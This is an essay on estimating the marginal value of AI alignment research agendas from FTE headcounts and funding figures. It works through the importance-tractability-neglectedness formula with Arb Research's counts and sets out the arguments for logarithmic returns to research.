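# Estimating the marginal value of alignment research agendas from headcounts and funding figures

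## The calculation in brief

Estimates of marginal value in AI alignment research are meant to show which line of research one more researcher or dollar would do the most good in. Funders face this question when they divide a budget, and researchers when they choose what to work on. Many of them answer it from headcounts, arguing that a newcomer will achieve more in a line of research with few people than in a crowded one. With an estimate of how many people already work on each line and some assumptions about how research progresses, this argument becomes a short calculation.

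The alignment problem is how to get AI systems to do what their designers and users intend, including systems too capable for people to check closely. A research agenda is one approach to alignment, with its own problem, methods and people. In data attribution, for example, researchers trace a model's behaviour back to particular examples in its training data. The boundaries between agendas are blurry. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey that covers about 70 agendas, treats an agenda as an abstraction spanning many papers and organisations. These may share methods or aims, or only leaders and collaborators.

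### Average and marginal value

The average value of the people on an agenda is all the good they have done, divided by their number. The marginal value is the good that one more person would add, given everyone already there. The two can differ greatly. Suppose that solving some problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, however a funder measures it, and that each doubling of the staff, starting from a single researcher, solves another 10 percent of the whole problem. After seven doublings, 128 people have solved 70 percent of it, an average of about 5.5 units per person. But the last doubling took 64 extra people to produce 100 units, or about 1.6 each, and the next will take 128 extra people to produce 100 units, or about 0.8 each. One more person would add about 1.1 units, a fifth of what a funder would expect from the average.

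Decisions about the next researcher or dollar therefore turn on the marginal figure, and nobody can read that figure off an agenda's past achievements.

### Three factors that multiply to one

Few people have a usable intuition about how much good the next $1,000 would do in, say, data attribution. The usual remedy is to split the question into parts that are easier to think about one at a time:

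- **Importance** is the good done per share of the problem solved.
- **Tractability** is the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in effort.
- **Neglectedness** is the proportional increase in effort per extra unit, where a unit is one researcher or one dollar.

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the marginal value, which is the good done per extra unit of effort. "Share of the problem solved" cancels between importance and tractability, and "proportional increase in effort" cancels between tractability and neglectedness.

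80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits the first version of this framework to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, developed it further with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. 80,000 Hours calls the three factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection* dates the nonprofit's original presentation to 2016. Solvability was then a qualitative score. Early in 2017, 80,000 Hours redefined it as the percentage of a problem that doubling resources is expected to solve, which gave it units that could cancel with those of the other two factors.

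"Share solved" is an expected share, so 80,000 Hours scores a 10 percent chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving 10 percent of it. The method can therefore handle research, which often succeeds all at once or not at all, including an agenda whose researchers will either find a proof or find nothing.

### The general form

Let N be the effort now going to an agenda, u(N) the good that this much effort does, and u_total the good done by solving the whole problem. The marginal value is u'(N), the slope of the curve at the present level of effort. A small extra amount of effort dN does u'(N) × dN of good, which is a share u'(N) × dN / u_total of the problem. It is also a proportional increase of dN / N. Dividing the share by the proportional increase gives

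tractability = u'(N) × N / u_total

Importance is u_total and neglectedness is 1/N. The product of all three is u'(N), as it should be.

This identity holds for any returns curve, so it cannot show on its own that a small agenda has a higher marginal value than a large one. N appears in the numerator of tractability and the denominator of neglectedness. If each extra person achieves exactly as much as the one before, as in labelling a fixed pile of documents by hand, the slope u'(N) is constant. Tractability then rises in proportion to N, which cancels the advantage of being neglected. Inferring a high marginal value from a low headcount therefore requires a further claim about returns, that an agenda's tractability does not rise enough as people join to make up for the crowding.

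Under the most common version of that claim, tractability does not change with N at all. Each doubling of effort solves the same share of the problem, whether it takes an agenda from 2 people to 4 or from 200 to 400. Economists and effective altruists call this pattern logarithmic returns, and one reason to expect it is that nobody knows beforehand how much effort a research problem will take. If s is the share solved per doubling, then going from N₀ units of effort to N solves

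s × log₂(N / N₀) = (s / ln 2) × ln(N / N₀)

of the problem. The slope of this expression with respect to N is (s / ln 2) / N. Write k for s / ln 2 and V for the value of the whole problem (the u_total of the general form), and the marginal value of one more unit of effort is

**V × k / N**

Here k is the tractability. If each doubling of effort solves 10 percent of the problem, k is 0.10 / ln 2, or about 0.144, so 1 percent more effort solves about 0.144 percent of the problem. A full doubling solves 10 percent rather than 14.4 percent because each equal addition of effort is a smaller proportional increase than the last. Some people use the 10 percent in place of k, which makes all their marginal values about 31 percent too low but doesn't change the ranking, since the error is proportionally the same for every agenda.

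### A worked example

Arb Research estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on most of the agendas it lists. One FTE is one person's full working time, or the same amount of time split among part-time workers. The estimates are rough, based on about two hours' work per entry, and are given as ranges. Reverse engineering, in which researchers try to work out the algorithms inside a trained model component by component, has an estimated 100 to 200 FTEs. Heuristic explanations has 1 to 10. Researchers on that agenda look for formal explanations of a network's behaviour that would let them predict when a new input will lead to something extreme.

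The formula takes a single figure, so the calculation uses the geometric mean of each range, which is the square root of the two ends multiplied together. It is the same factor above the low end as below the high end. This gives 141 FTEs for reverse engineering and 3.2 (3.16 before rounding) for heuristic explanations. For importance and tractability, the calculation assumes V = 1,000 units and 10 percent solved per doubling for both agendas. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either one for any alignment agenda.

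| | Reverse engineering | Heuristic explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Importance, V (illustrative) | 1,000 units | 1,000 units |
| Tractability, k (illustrative) | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Effort, N | 141 FTEs | 3.2 FTEs |
| Neglectedness, 1/N | 0.0071 | 0.316 |
| Value of one more researcher, V × k / N | about 1.0 unit | about 46 units |

One more researcher adds 0.7 percent to the effort on reverse engineering and almost a third to the effort on heuristic explanations. Everything else in the two columns is the same, so the 45-fold gap is just the ratio of the two headcounts, 141 to 3.16. The calculation uses no information about the science of either agenda.

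The same calculation for three more agendas gives about 2.0 units for sparse coding (50 to 100 FTEs), 3.4 for data attribution (30 to 60) and 4.6 for guaranteed-safe AI (10 to 100). In sparse coding, researchers break a model's internal activity into separate, interpretable features. In guaranteed-safe AI, they aim to build systems whose outputs have quantitative guarantees against a formal safety specification. With V and k held equal, ranking all five agendas by marginal value gives the reverse of their order by headcount.

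V × k / N is a rate, accurate only for small additions, so it overstates the value of adding a whole person to a group of about three. Taking heuristic explanations from 3.16 to 4.16 FTEs solves 10 percent × log₂(4.16 / 3.16), or just under 4 percent of the problem, which is worth about 40 units rather than the 46 the formula gives. For reverse engineering the difference is negligible.

### How much the result depends on the made-up numbers

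The absolute values depend completely on the assumptions, including the one that doubling resources removes 10 percent of the damage. 80,000 Hours suggests that a doubling might remove 10 to 100 percent where progress is easy, and perhaps 1 percent where it is slow. Ten percent is the bottom of the easy range, and a pessimist about alignment could reasonably choose 1 percent, which would cut every marginal value to a tenth, giving 0.1 unit for reverse engineering and 4.6 for heuristic explanations.

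Pessimism that applied equally to both agendas would not change the ratio between them. To close the gap, someone would have to argue that reverse engineering is 45 times as important as heuristic explanations, 45 times as tractable, or some combination, such as nine times as important and five times as tractable. That would be hard to argue, but not absurd. Someone who gave heuristic explanations a 1% chance of leading anywhere and reverse engineering a 50% chance would already consider reverse engineering 50 times as tractable, which is enough to close the gap.

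80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, so that users can add scores instead of multiplying. It says it has reasonable confidence in a ranking when two problems differ by 4 points (a hundredfold) or more, and it treats a difference of 3 or less as more like a close call. The 45-fold lead of heuristic explanations over reverse engineering comes to 3.3 points, which falls between the two thresholds even though the pair was chosen from the extreme ends of the headcounts. The other three agendas are within a factor of five of reverse engineering, or 1.4 points, so by this standard the order among those four is a close call.

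### Dollars instead of people

The formula also works with money, provided that N is in dollars too. For illustration, if a researcher costs $200,000 a year in salary, computing and overheads, then reverse engineering, at 141 FTEs, costs about $28 million a year. Another $100,000 adds 1,000 × 0.144 / 28 million × 100,000, or about 0.5 units. This is half of what a researcher adds, because $100,000 is half of a researcher's annual cost. Ranking agendas by dollars would give the same order as ranking them by headcount if they all spent the same per person. But an agenda whose members train large models spends far more per person than one whose members prove theorems, so the theorem-proving agenda looks more neglected when measured in dollars than in headcount.

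A funder who knows the team and the experiment can sometimes judge directly what a grant would achieve, without needing the headcount or the size of the whole problem. Critics of the three-factor method argue that anyone who can fill in all three factors has in effect already estimated the marginal value, so the split adds no information. The defence is that people find it easier to judge how far a doubling of effort would get, and how many people there are, than to judge directly what the next $1,000 would achieve, and that mistakes are easier to spot in the separate factors. This defence is good for a whole agenda that the funder knows only in outline, but weak for a specific proposal from people she knows.

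### The choices behind the arithmetic

The example took only a few lines because it left several choices unexamined:

1. Where an agenda begins and ends, and who counts as working on it.
2. Whether each doubling of effort really does solve the same share of the problem.
3. Which returns curve to use if it does not, and what happens to the 45-fold gap under that curve.
4. Whether N should be this year's effort, everything spent so far, or some allowance for the people who will arrive later.
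5. How to set V and k without counting neglect a second time, for instance by calling an agenda tractable because nobody has yet tried the obvious ideas.
6. How wrong the counts can be before the order changes. The range for heuristic explanations alone, 1 to 10 FTEs, puts the next researcher's value anywhere from 144 units down to 14.
7. What to do with a ranking, given that a grant usually pays for more than one researcher and that most researchers cannot move freely between agendas.
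8. Which disagreements about agendas have nothing to do with how many people work on them.

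## Scoping an agenda and counting the effort on it

In the formula V × k / N, V and N have to refer to the same problem. If V is the value of solving data attribution, then N is everyone whose work helps solve it, whatever they call themselves, and nobody else. A funder therefore needs to write down what solving the problem would mean before counting people.

### Matching importance to the count

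The most common mistake is to estimate the importance of a broad problem but count only the people working on a narrow part of it. Suppose someone wants more work on "improving institutional decision-making". They estimate its importance by asking how much the world would gain if governments and large companies made better decisions, which is a great deal. Then they count the people who use that phrase to describe their job, and find very few. This makes the cause look far more neglected than it is, because auditors, civil service reformers and management researchers also improve institutions' decisions and have already done much of the easy work.

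When people compare the billions of dollars that companies spend on developing AI with the few hundred researchers who work on its safety, they usually count only technical researchers working on catastrophic risks, and leave out regulators, campaigners and the engineers who make models more reliable. Safety research may well be neglected, but the comparison can't establish that unless the estimate of its importance is limited to the same technical work.

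Data attribution, with 42 FTEs at the midpoint of its range, shows how much the mistake can matter. A funder might argue that it matters because it helps get AI training data right. Four other agendas in Arb Research's review share that aim. They cover filtering harmful material out of the data, catching examples planted by attackers, improving the feedback people give to models, and generating new training examples with AI. The midpoints of all five agendas add up to 193 FTEs. Suppose, for illustration, that getting training data right is worth 4,000 units, that data attribution could deliver 1,000 of them, and that k is 0.144 throughout.

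| Scope of importance | Scope of count | V | N | Value of one more researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data attribution | Data attribution | 1,000 | 42 | 3.4 units |
| All training-data work | All training-data work | 4,000 | 193 | 3.0 units |
| All training-data work | Data attribution | 4,000 | 42 | 13.6 units |

Both consistent calculations give about 3 units for data attribution. The mismatched one gives four times as much, which puts data attribution well above guaranteed-safe AI (4.6 in the first calculation), although the facts about both agendas are the same.

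A funder who spots a mismatch can narrow the importance estimate to fit the headcount or widen the headcount instead. She could also keep both and lower tractability, because 42 people working on one method can't make much progress on the broad problem. Narrowing the importance estimate is usually easiest, because the narrow headcount already exists. She then also has to ask how much of the broad problem the method could solve with unlimited staff, and V should include only that part. For example, perfect data attribution would reveal which examples taught a model to deceive its users, but someone would still have to decide what to train the model on instead.

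Widening both sides together can also go wrong if the funder relies on rules of thumb for tractability, such as the rule that problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of 100. For example, a project to vaccinate 100 people could be redefined to include another 100,000 who live in a war zone that no vaccinator can reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold, but the count of effort barely changes because hardly anyone is working on the war zone. If the funder lets tractability fall by a factor of 100 at most, the project now looks at least ten times better, though the next dollar would still go to vaccinating the original 100 people. The same thing happens to an alignment agenda when its supporters describe success as a world in which advanced AI goes well.

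The opposite mismatch makes a neglected problem look crowded. Many people work on the risk of nuclear war, but far fewer work on how people would survive a nuclear winter. Someone who estimates the value of only the nuclear winter work but counts everyone in the wider field will conclude that that work needs no more help.

### What belongs in the count

In *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, Owen Cotton-Barratt gives rules for counting the resources already going to a problem. He includes the labour of people who work on it in their spare time. He weights for talent, since doubling a field's budget would not bring in twice as many equally good people. He also includes a fraction of the effort of people working on something else that happens to help, equal to the amount of fully dedicated work that would help as much.

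These adjustments can be large. For nuclear fusion research, he found $1.5 billion in current spending through a quick search, then raised it to $5 billion to allow for inputs other than money. He estimated a benefit of $22 per extra dollar, which would have been about $72 without the adjustment.

His anti-ageing example is more extreme. The SENS Foundation, a charity working on the problem, had a budget of about $4 million a year. Worldwide stem cell research probably had a budget in the low billions, but only part of it was relevant, and some basic biology also helped a little. He settled on a total of $1 billion, and warned that this could be ten times too high or too low. With his other inputs, that total gives a cost of about $114 for an extra year of healthy life. Counting only the charity's $4 million gives 46 cents, which is low enough to be a reason to recheck the count.

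The fraction for partly relevant work is the hardest to choose, and alignment agendas have a lot of such work around them. For example, engineers at AI companies trace outputs back to training data to settle copyright questions or fix bugs, and some of their methods would be useful for data attribution. Suppose there are 200 of these engineers, each a tenth as useful to the agenda as a dedicated researcher, and 30 students who each spend a tenth of their time on it. Together they add 23 FTEs to the original 42, and the value of one more researcher drops from 3.4 units to 2.2. A sceptic who thought the engineers' work was worth nothing to alignment would count only the students and get about 3.2.

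Talent weights have to apply to the newcomer as well. If she gets half as much done as a typical member of the group, she adds half an FTE, and her marginal value is half of what the formula gives for a full FTE. This matters in practice because 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If each did three months of full-time research, they would add up to between 500 and 625 FTEs, roughly as many as some estimates give for the entire technical field. Most funders would value a fellow's three months at more than zero but less than three months from an experienced researcher.

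### Where the published counts come from

The most detailed headcount of the whole field dates from September 2025. Its compiler used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find organisations that do technical AI safety research. He then looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed its FTEs intuitively. The total was about 600 at just under 70 active organisations, up from about 300 in his estimate for 2022. He counted about 500 more in policy, governance and advocacy. Small corrections have moved the technical total between 604 and 620. For example, readers noticed that one organisation was listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

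Readers objected mainly to the figures for the large AI companies. The headcount gives Google DeepMind 30 FTEs, Anthropic 40 and OpenAI 15. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members. Arb Research's review names 29 people there under the heading "some names", so 30 for the whole company looks low. The same review lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, which at 40 FTEs would average three people each, though a few, such as trust and safety, do little alignment research. The compiler replied that he had counted teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and agreed that he could be missing many staff who work on it some of the time.

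Universities have a similar problem. The headcount put Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI at 10 FTEs, but a researcher there estimated 18. He also pointed out that a list of safety organisations omits academics who work on safety outside them, and that this list had missed several Chinese groups. Another reader noticed that the compiler's figures for past years rose with each revision, and inferred that the current total might need to go up by 50 to 100 percent. Part of that rise came from a change in how the compiler modelled each organisation's early years, which weakens the inference. Still, nearly all the specific corrections to the technical list were upward.

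Press estimates are coarser. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That means a few hundred people, which agrees with the headcount about as closely as such a rough guess can.

#### Counts by agenda

Arb Research's figures divide the field much more finely and are the only one of the three sets here to give people per agenda. They cover the year to 30 November 2025 and use only public information. The table lists 74 agendas, 63 of them with an FTE figure. The 11 without one include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and agent foundations, a well-known line of theoretical work. Neither can be ranked by headcount without an estimate from another source. For iterative alignment, the everyday work of adjusting models'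 behaviour through training, the review gives a figure of more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", based on the post-training teams at most companies.

The 63 figures add up to about 1,140 FTEs at the low ends and 2,870 at the high ends, even with each "100+" entry counted as 100. The low total is nearly twice the headcount of 600. Some of the difference must come from people missing from the headcount, and some probably comes from people counted more than once in the review, since according to its *Methodology* page, people and work can appear under several agendas. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, appears under reverse engineering, sparse coding and the monitoring of models' written reasoning. Proper FTEs would divide his time among the three, but different members of the team wrote different entries. "Pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have the same ten names and the same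 range, 30 to 60, so they look very much like one group counted twice.

#### Counts of papers

Papers are easier to count than people. In a project from 2026, a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and sorted them by topic. It classed 2,328 as AI safety, including 8.3 percent of the papers accepted so far in 2026. A search of the safety papers for links to known safety organisations and funders found one in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved. By the project's own estimate, the search missed about 10 percent of affiliations, but even allowing for that, most safety papers came from people whom a headcount by organisation would miss. The project does not show how many of those people work on the problems that alignment funders care about, because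 the classifier did not score a paper's relevance to catastrophic risk.

Conference papers are a poor guide to agendas whose researchers publish elsewhere. AI control is the study of how to get useful work safely out of an AI system that may be trying to subvert its overseers. The project found 9 conference papers on control across all eight years, whereas Arb Research lists 22 pieces of work on control from a single year. A funder who relied on the conference figures would think that almost no one was working on control.

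All three sources cover interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so it is possible to compare them directly:

| Source | Interpretability | Share of the source's total |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount by organisation, 2025 | 122 FTEs | about 20% |
| Arb Research, 14 agendas added together | 384 to 934 FTEs | about a third |
| Conference papers, 2019 to 2026 | 657 papers | 28% |

The two FTE figures differ at least threefold, partly because the headcount puts each organisation in a single category and so counts Google DeepMind's interpretability team under "miscellaneous". The shares are much closer than the counts, which is encouraging because a ranking depends on the ratios between agendas.

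#### Counts of money

None of these sources adds up funding by agenda. Arb Research names the funders of most agendas but does not collate the amounts, and it gives only a few partial figures. It records more than $1 million for emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on one narrow bad behaviour to misbehave generally, and $289,000 from one funder to one organisation that studies models' values. The figure for Google DeepMind, £1.3 billion in 2024, covers the whole company and leaves out most of its spending, such as the computing for its Gemini models. The conference-paper project counted how many papers thank each funder, and found 120 for Coefficient Giving and 10 for the next funder. An acknowledgement may stand for a $5,000 travel grant or a laboratory's whole budget, though, so these counts are a poor guide to how much each funder gave.

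A funder who wants a dollar figure will therefore usually have to convert from FTEs, and any error in the headcount will carry over to that figure.

### The running example

The five agendas from the first calculation come from Arb Research's table. The last column gives the number of papers and posts the review lists for each.

| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | Geometric midpoint, N | Papers and posts listed |
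|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 141 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 71 | 44 |
| Data attribution | 30–60 | 42 | 12 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 | 32 | 5 |
| Heuristic explanations | 1–10 | 3.2 | 5 |

The choice of midpoint hardly matters for a narrow range. The ordinary average of 100 and 200 is 150, only 6 percent above the geometric midpoint. But the ordinary average of 1 and 10 is 5.5, 74 percent above the geometric midpoint of 3.2. Using ordinary averages for both agendas would cut the gap between reverse engineering and heuristic explanations from 45-fold to 27-fold.

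The geometric midpoint suits the wide ranges better because the people who gave them seem to be thinking in orders of magnitude. Ten of the 63 agendas with figures have the range 1 to 10, and another eleven have 10 to 50. Someone who writes "1 to 10" after two hours' work means something like "a handful" and hasn't established that nine people are as likely as two. If equal ratios are equally likely, so that 1 to 2 is as probable as 5 to 10, then half the probability in a range of 1 to 10 lies below the geometric midpoint of 3.2. About three quarters lies below the ordinary average of 5.5.

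A second reason to use the geometric mean is that the formula uses 1/N rather than N. For a headcount range of 1 to 10, taking the ordinary average of the endpoints and then inverting it gives a neglectedness of 0.18, while inverting the endpoints first and then averaging gives 0.55. With geometric means, both orders give 0.316, so the estimate does not depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

None of this makes 3.2 an accurate count, but it can be checked against other figures. Heuristic explanations is mainly the project of the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit with 4 FTEs in the 2025 headcount, and Arb Research names five people working on the agenda. The true figure is therefore probably nearer the middle of the range than either end. No single organisation offers a similar check for reverse engineering, because the people working on it are spread across companies, nonprofits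 and universities.

Measuring effort by papers instead of FTEs puts sparse coding at the crowded end and makes the differences between agendas much smaller. Reverse engineering has 45 times the FTEs of heuristic explanations but fewer than seven times the papers, and sparse coding has more papers than reverse engineering with half the FTEs. FTEs are the better measure for most purposes, because agendas differ in how much they publish and some papers take a year while others take two weeks. But the review's FTE figures are guesses, so they are less reliable than its paper counts.

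### Splitting and merging agendas

Every count depends on how someone divided the field into agendas, and those divisions change. Arb Research split and merged many agendas while preparing the 2025 edition of its review, changed the top-level division from the year before, and warns that the taxonomy is specific to that year. The previous edition, *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024* (2024), at first left out social-instinct AGI, an agenda on the 2023 list, although the researcher behind it was working on it as before. The reviewers added a section after he mentioned the omission in a comment.

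If every agenda is assigned the same V, the estimated value of one more researcher depends on how the agendas are divided. If a reviewer merges reverse engineering and sparse coding, which have 212 FTEs between them, and gives the merged agenda the same 1,000 units as every other, one more researcher is worth 0.7 units. Before the merger, one more researcher on sparse coding was worth 2.0. Splitting an agenda has the opposite effect. Researchers on heuristic explanations hope to use their methods both to estimate the probability of rare, extreme outputs and to notice when a model is behaving normally for abnormal reasons. Listing these as two agendas, each with 1.6 FTEs and 1,000 units, raises the value of one more researcher from 46 units to 91.

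In both cases, the problem is that every agenda gets 1,000 units, so each split adds 1,000 units of total importance and each merger removes 1,000. Instead, the importance of the parts should add up to the importance of the whole. If the two halves of heuristic explanations are worth 500 units each, one more researcher is worth 46 units in either half, as before. If the merged interpretability agenda is worth 2,000 units, one more researcher on it is worth 1.4. This is the average of 1.0 and 2.0 weighted by headcount, which a funder should expect if newcomers divide between the two agendas in the same proportions as the people already there.

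Splitting an agenda can also reveal real differences. Arb Research sorts the papers on reverse engineering into work on a model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and work on its activations (the numbers that change with each input). If 100 of the 141 FTEs were on weights and 41 on activations, and each part was worth 500 units, one more researcher would be worth 0.7 units on weights and 1.8 on activations. The single figure of 1.0 would have hidden a difference worth acting on. The conclusion depends on the two parts being equally valuable. If the funder has no view about that and entered 500 for both just to fill in the estimate, activations look neglected only because of her arbitrary choice.

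Category size alone can produce large gaps between estimates of marginal value. The conference-paper project treats interpretability as one subject, while Arb Research divides it into 14 agendas. One of these is model diffing, which studies what changes inside a model when further training alters its behaviour. Model diffing has 10 to 30 FTEs, with a midpoint of 17. On the running assumptions, one more person there is worth 8.3 units. One more person on the whole of interpretability is worth 0.24 units, using the sum of the 14 midpoints (589 FTEs) and still with 1,000 units. The two figures differ by a factor of 34, though they could describe the same person doing the same experiment.

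The most useful boundary for an agenda depends on the purpose of the count. Headcounts matter to marginal value because the people already working on an agenda have found some of the easy results, so the count should include the people whose results would make a newcomer's work less necessary. For model diffing, that includes some of the people who work on sparse coding. The review lists the same paper under both agendas, a study of crosscoders, which are a sparse-coding tool for comparing two models. A newcomer who planned to improve crosscoders would be competing with both groups, so the 17 FTEs under model diffing would understate how many people had already worked on the problem.

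## Why returns to research might be logarithmic

The 45-fold gap between reverse engineering and heuristic explanations depends on the claim that every doubling of effort solves the same share of a problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt gives the fullest defence of that claim in a series of posts from around 2014. He derives the pattern in two ways, one treating an area of research as a single problem that people either solve or fail to solve, and the other treating it as a collection of many problems, some far harder than others. The two derivations rest on different assumptions, so an agenda can satisfy one set and not the other.

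### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt starts with a problem of fixed but unknown difficulty, D. Researchers solve it once they have put in D units of effort, and make no partial gains before then. A charity can estimate fairly well what it would cost to give every child a laptop, but nobody can say, even to the nearest factor of ten, how much work it would take to settle the Goldbach conjecture, an old unsolved question about prime numbers, or to write down a concrete description of human values.

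For someone this ignorant, it makes more sense to give each doubling of D the same probability, so that 1 to 2 researcher-years is as likely as 10 to 20 or 500 to 1,000. This is called a log-uniform distribution. If she instead treated every value from 1 to 1,000 as equally likely, she would be 90 percent sure that the problem needs more than 100 researcher-years, which is a strong opinion for someone who knows so little about D.

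Logarithmic returns follow at once. Suppose, for illustration, that D could be anything from 1 to 1,024 researcher-years. That range contains ten doublings, so each one has a 10 percent chance of containing D. Going from 1 researcher-year to 2 buys a 10 percent chance of success, and so does going from 512 to 1,024, at 512 times the cost. In general, if a is the lowest plausible difficulty and b the highest, the chance of success by the time researchers have spent N units of effort is

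ln(N / a) / ln(b / a)

and the chance that one more unit adds is the slope of that expression:

1 / (N × ln(b / a))

This is the k / N of the first calculation, with k = 1 / ln(b / a). (N here means all the effort that has ever gone into the problem, whereas Arb Research's FTE figures cover one year. A later section deals with the difference.) For a range of 1 to 1,024, k is 0.144, the value used for every agenda so far. The earlier assumption of 10 percent per doubling therefore matches the view of a funder who thinks the difficulty could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. A millionfold range gives 5 percent per doubling. If she also thinks there is an even chance that the problem has no solution, she should halve whichever figure she gets.

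Cotton-Barratt suggests a test for whether someone is ignorant enough for this to apply. They should not give any tenfold range of difficulty, such as 10 to 100 researcher-years, more than a 30 percent chance of containing D. The thousandfold range narrowly fails, since each of its three tenfold steps gets about 33 percent. Anyone who passes the test with probabilities spread evenly can expect at most about 9 percent from a doubling. He treats the 30 percent as adjustable, so 9 percent is only a rough ceiling, but someone who expects 50 percent from a doubling is claiming to know a good deal about how hard the problem is.

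Cotton-Barratt claims that a person who is unsure of the order of magnitude will usually have a wide, smooth probability curve with one hump on a logarithmic scale, and that a flat line approximates the middle of that curve fairly well. In the example he draws, the flat line is never off by much more than a factor of two in that middle range. It can't fit everywhere, because the probabilities have to add up to one.

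#### What failure so far implies

If researchers would recognise a solution and have not found one after N units of effort, then D must be greater than N. The probability below N moves to the values above it, and the chance of success from one more unit becomes 1 / (N × ln(b / N)). After 32 researcher-years without success, five of the ten doublings are left and each now has a 20 percent chance. After 512 researcher-years, the next doubling is certain to succeed. This absurd result shows how much the estimates depend on the upper limit of 1,024, which the funder made up and would surely revise before she reached it.

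Cotton-Barratt compares this with a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. The chance of success from one more unit is then α / N, where α is a constant that sets how quickly the probability falls as difficulty rises. Past failure therefore doesn't change the chance of success over the next doubling.

The choice between the two matters for a ranking. Suppose for simplicity that reverse engineering and heuristic explanations are each exactly one year old, so that their headcounts equal their total effort, and that each is a single unsolved problem with a difficulty between 1 and 1,024 researcher-years. With the upper limit, one more researcher on heuristic explanations is worth about 15 times as much as one more on reverse engineering. With a Pareto distribution and the same α for both, the ratio is 45 again. Confidence in an upper limit should therefore make a funder more hopeful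 about an agenda that has already spent a lot of effort without solving its problem. I expect few funders to have that confidence about alignment, which favours the Pareto version.

### Many problems of different difficulty

Most agendas look more like a long list of problems than a single one, and Cotton-Barratt has a separate argument for these. He assumes that each problem in the area has a difficulty and a benefit, that the difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are on average as valuable as easy ones, and that no single benefit is far larger than the rest.

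Suppose the area has ten problems that take about one month of work each, ten that take about ten months, ten that take about 100, and so on. Researchers start with the easiest. The first batch takes 10 months, the second 100 and the third 1,000. Since difficulty is unrelated to benefit, each batch does about the same amount of good. Every tenfold increase in effort therefore adds about the same benefit, and every doubling adds a smaller but also roughly constant amount.

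Real researchers don't know the difficulties in advance. If they knew everything, they would take the problems in order of benefit per unit of cost. Those ratios would also range over several orders of magnitude, so the same reasoning gives roughly logarithmic returns. If they knew nothing, they might work on all the problems at once with equal effort. Cotton-Barratt expects real behaviour to fall between these extremes, and he used a spreadsheet to test the case where researchers know nothing.

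His test has 100 equally valuable problems. The first has a difficulty of 1 and each later one is 5% harder than the one before, so the hardest has a difficulty of 125. Solving them all takes about 2,610 units of effort (his post gives 2,484, which leaves out the last problem). If returns were logarithmic, marginal value after 1,000 units would be a fifth of what it was after 200. If researchers spread their effort equally over all unsolved problems, they solve 16 problems in the first 200 units and 58 in the first 1,000, and marginal value falls to about a quarter instead. The table also shows the figures for solving the problems one at a time, easiest first.

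| Effort so far | Logarithmic prediction | Easiest first | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 units | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 units | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 2,000 units | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

*Marginal value, as a multiple of its value after 200 units.*

Returns follow the logarithmic prediction closely when researchers work through the problems in order, but depart from it when they work on all of them at once. The departure comes mostly in the later stages, because the effort is split among fewer problems as some are solved. When Cotton-Barratt extended the list to 200 problems, marginal value fell by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, close to the predicted 2. He doubts that the distortion matters much in practice, since work in a field usually raises more questions than it settles. He suggests the classification of finite simple groups, a huge but limited project in mathematics,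 as a possible exception.

#### How much the set-up builds in

In a spreadsheet where each problem is 5 percent harder than the last, logarithmic returns follow almost directly from the set-up. *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes it easier to see what that set-up assumes. It sorts opportunities by how much good they do per dollar and models how much money each level could absorb. Returns are logarithmic when halving the minimum good per dollar a funder accepts doubles the total she can spend, and Cotton-Barratt's 100 problems fit that pattern. If halving that minimum more than doubles the total, marginal value falls more slowly than 1/N.

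In a comment there, Cotton-Barratt writes that he still leans towards his own assumption for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs. But he says it may be wrong for opportunities to fund research, because a funder who advertises will find a lot of mediocre work to pay for. This distinction matters for alignment, where fellowship programmes now attract thousands of applicants.

*better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a post about what an AI system gains by thinking for longer, argues that the low-hanging-fruit model largely "assumes the conclusion", but describes other processes that also give logarithmic returns. If researchers generate many ideas and keep the best one, its expected quality grows at most logarithmically with the number of ideas, unless exceptionally good ideas are fairly common. If an insight requires combining several components, each added component multiplies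 the number of combinations to search, so a steady gain per component also gives logarithmic returns. The case for logarithmic returns therefore depends less on any one model, but each explanation still depends on gains being about equal at every scale, and nobody has checked that for alignment.

Alignment researchers are most likely to reject the assumption that benefit and difficulty are unrelated. Many think that hard problems, such as overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, matter far more than easy ones. If they are right, later doublings do more good than early ones, and a crowded agenda loses less of its marginal value than the formula implies. But Cotton-Barratt notes that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes have the largest benefits, in which case returns diminish faster.

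### Expected returns and observed returns

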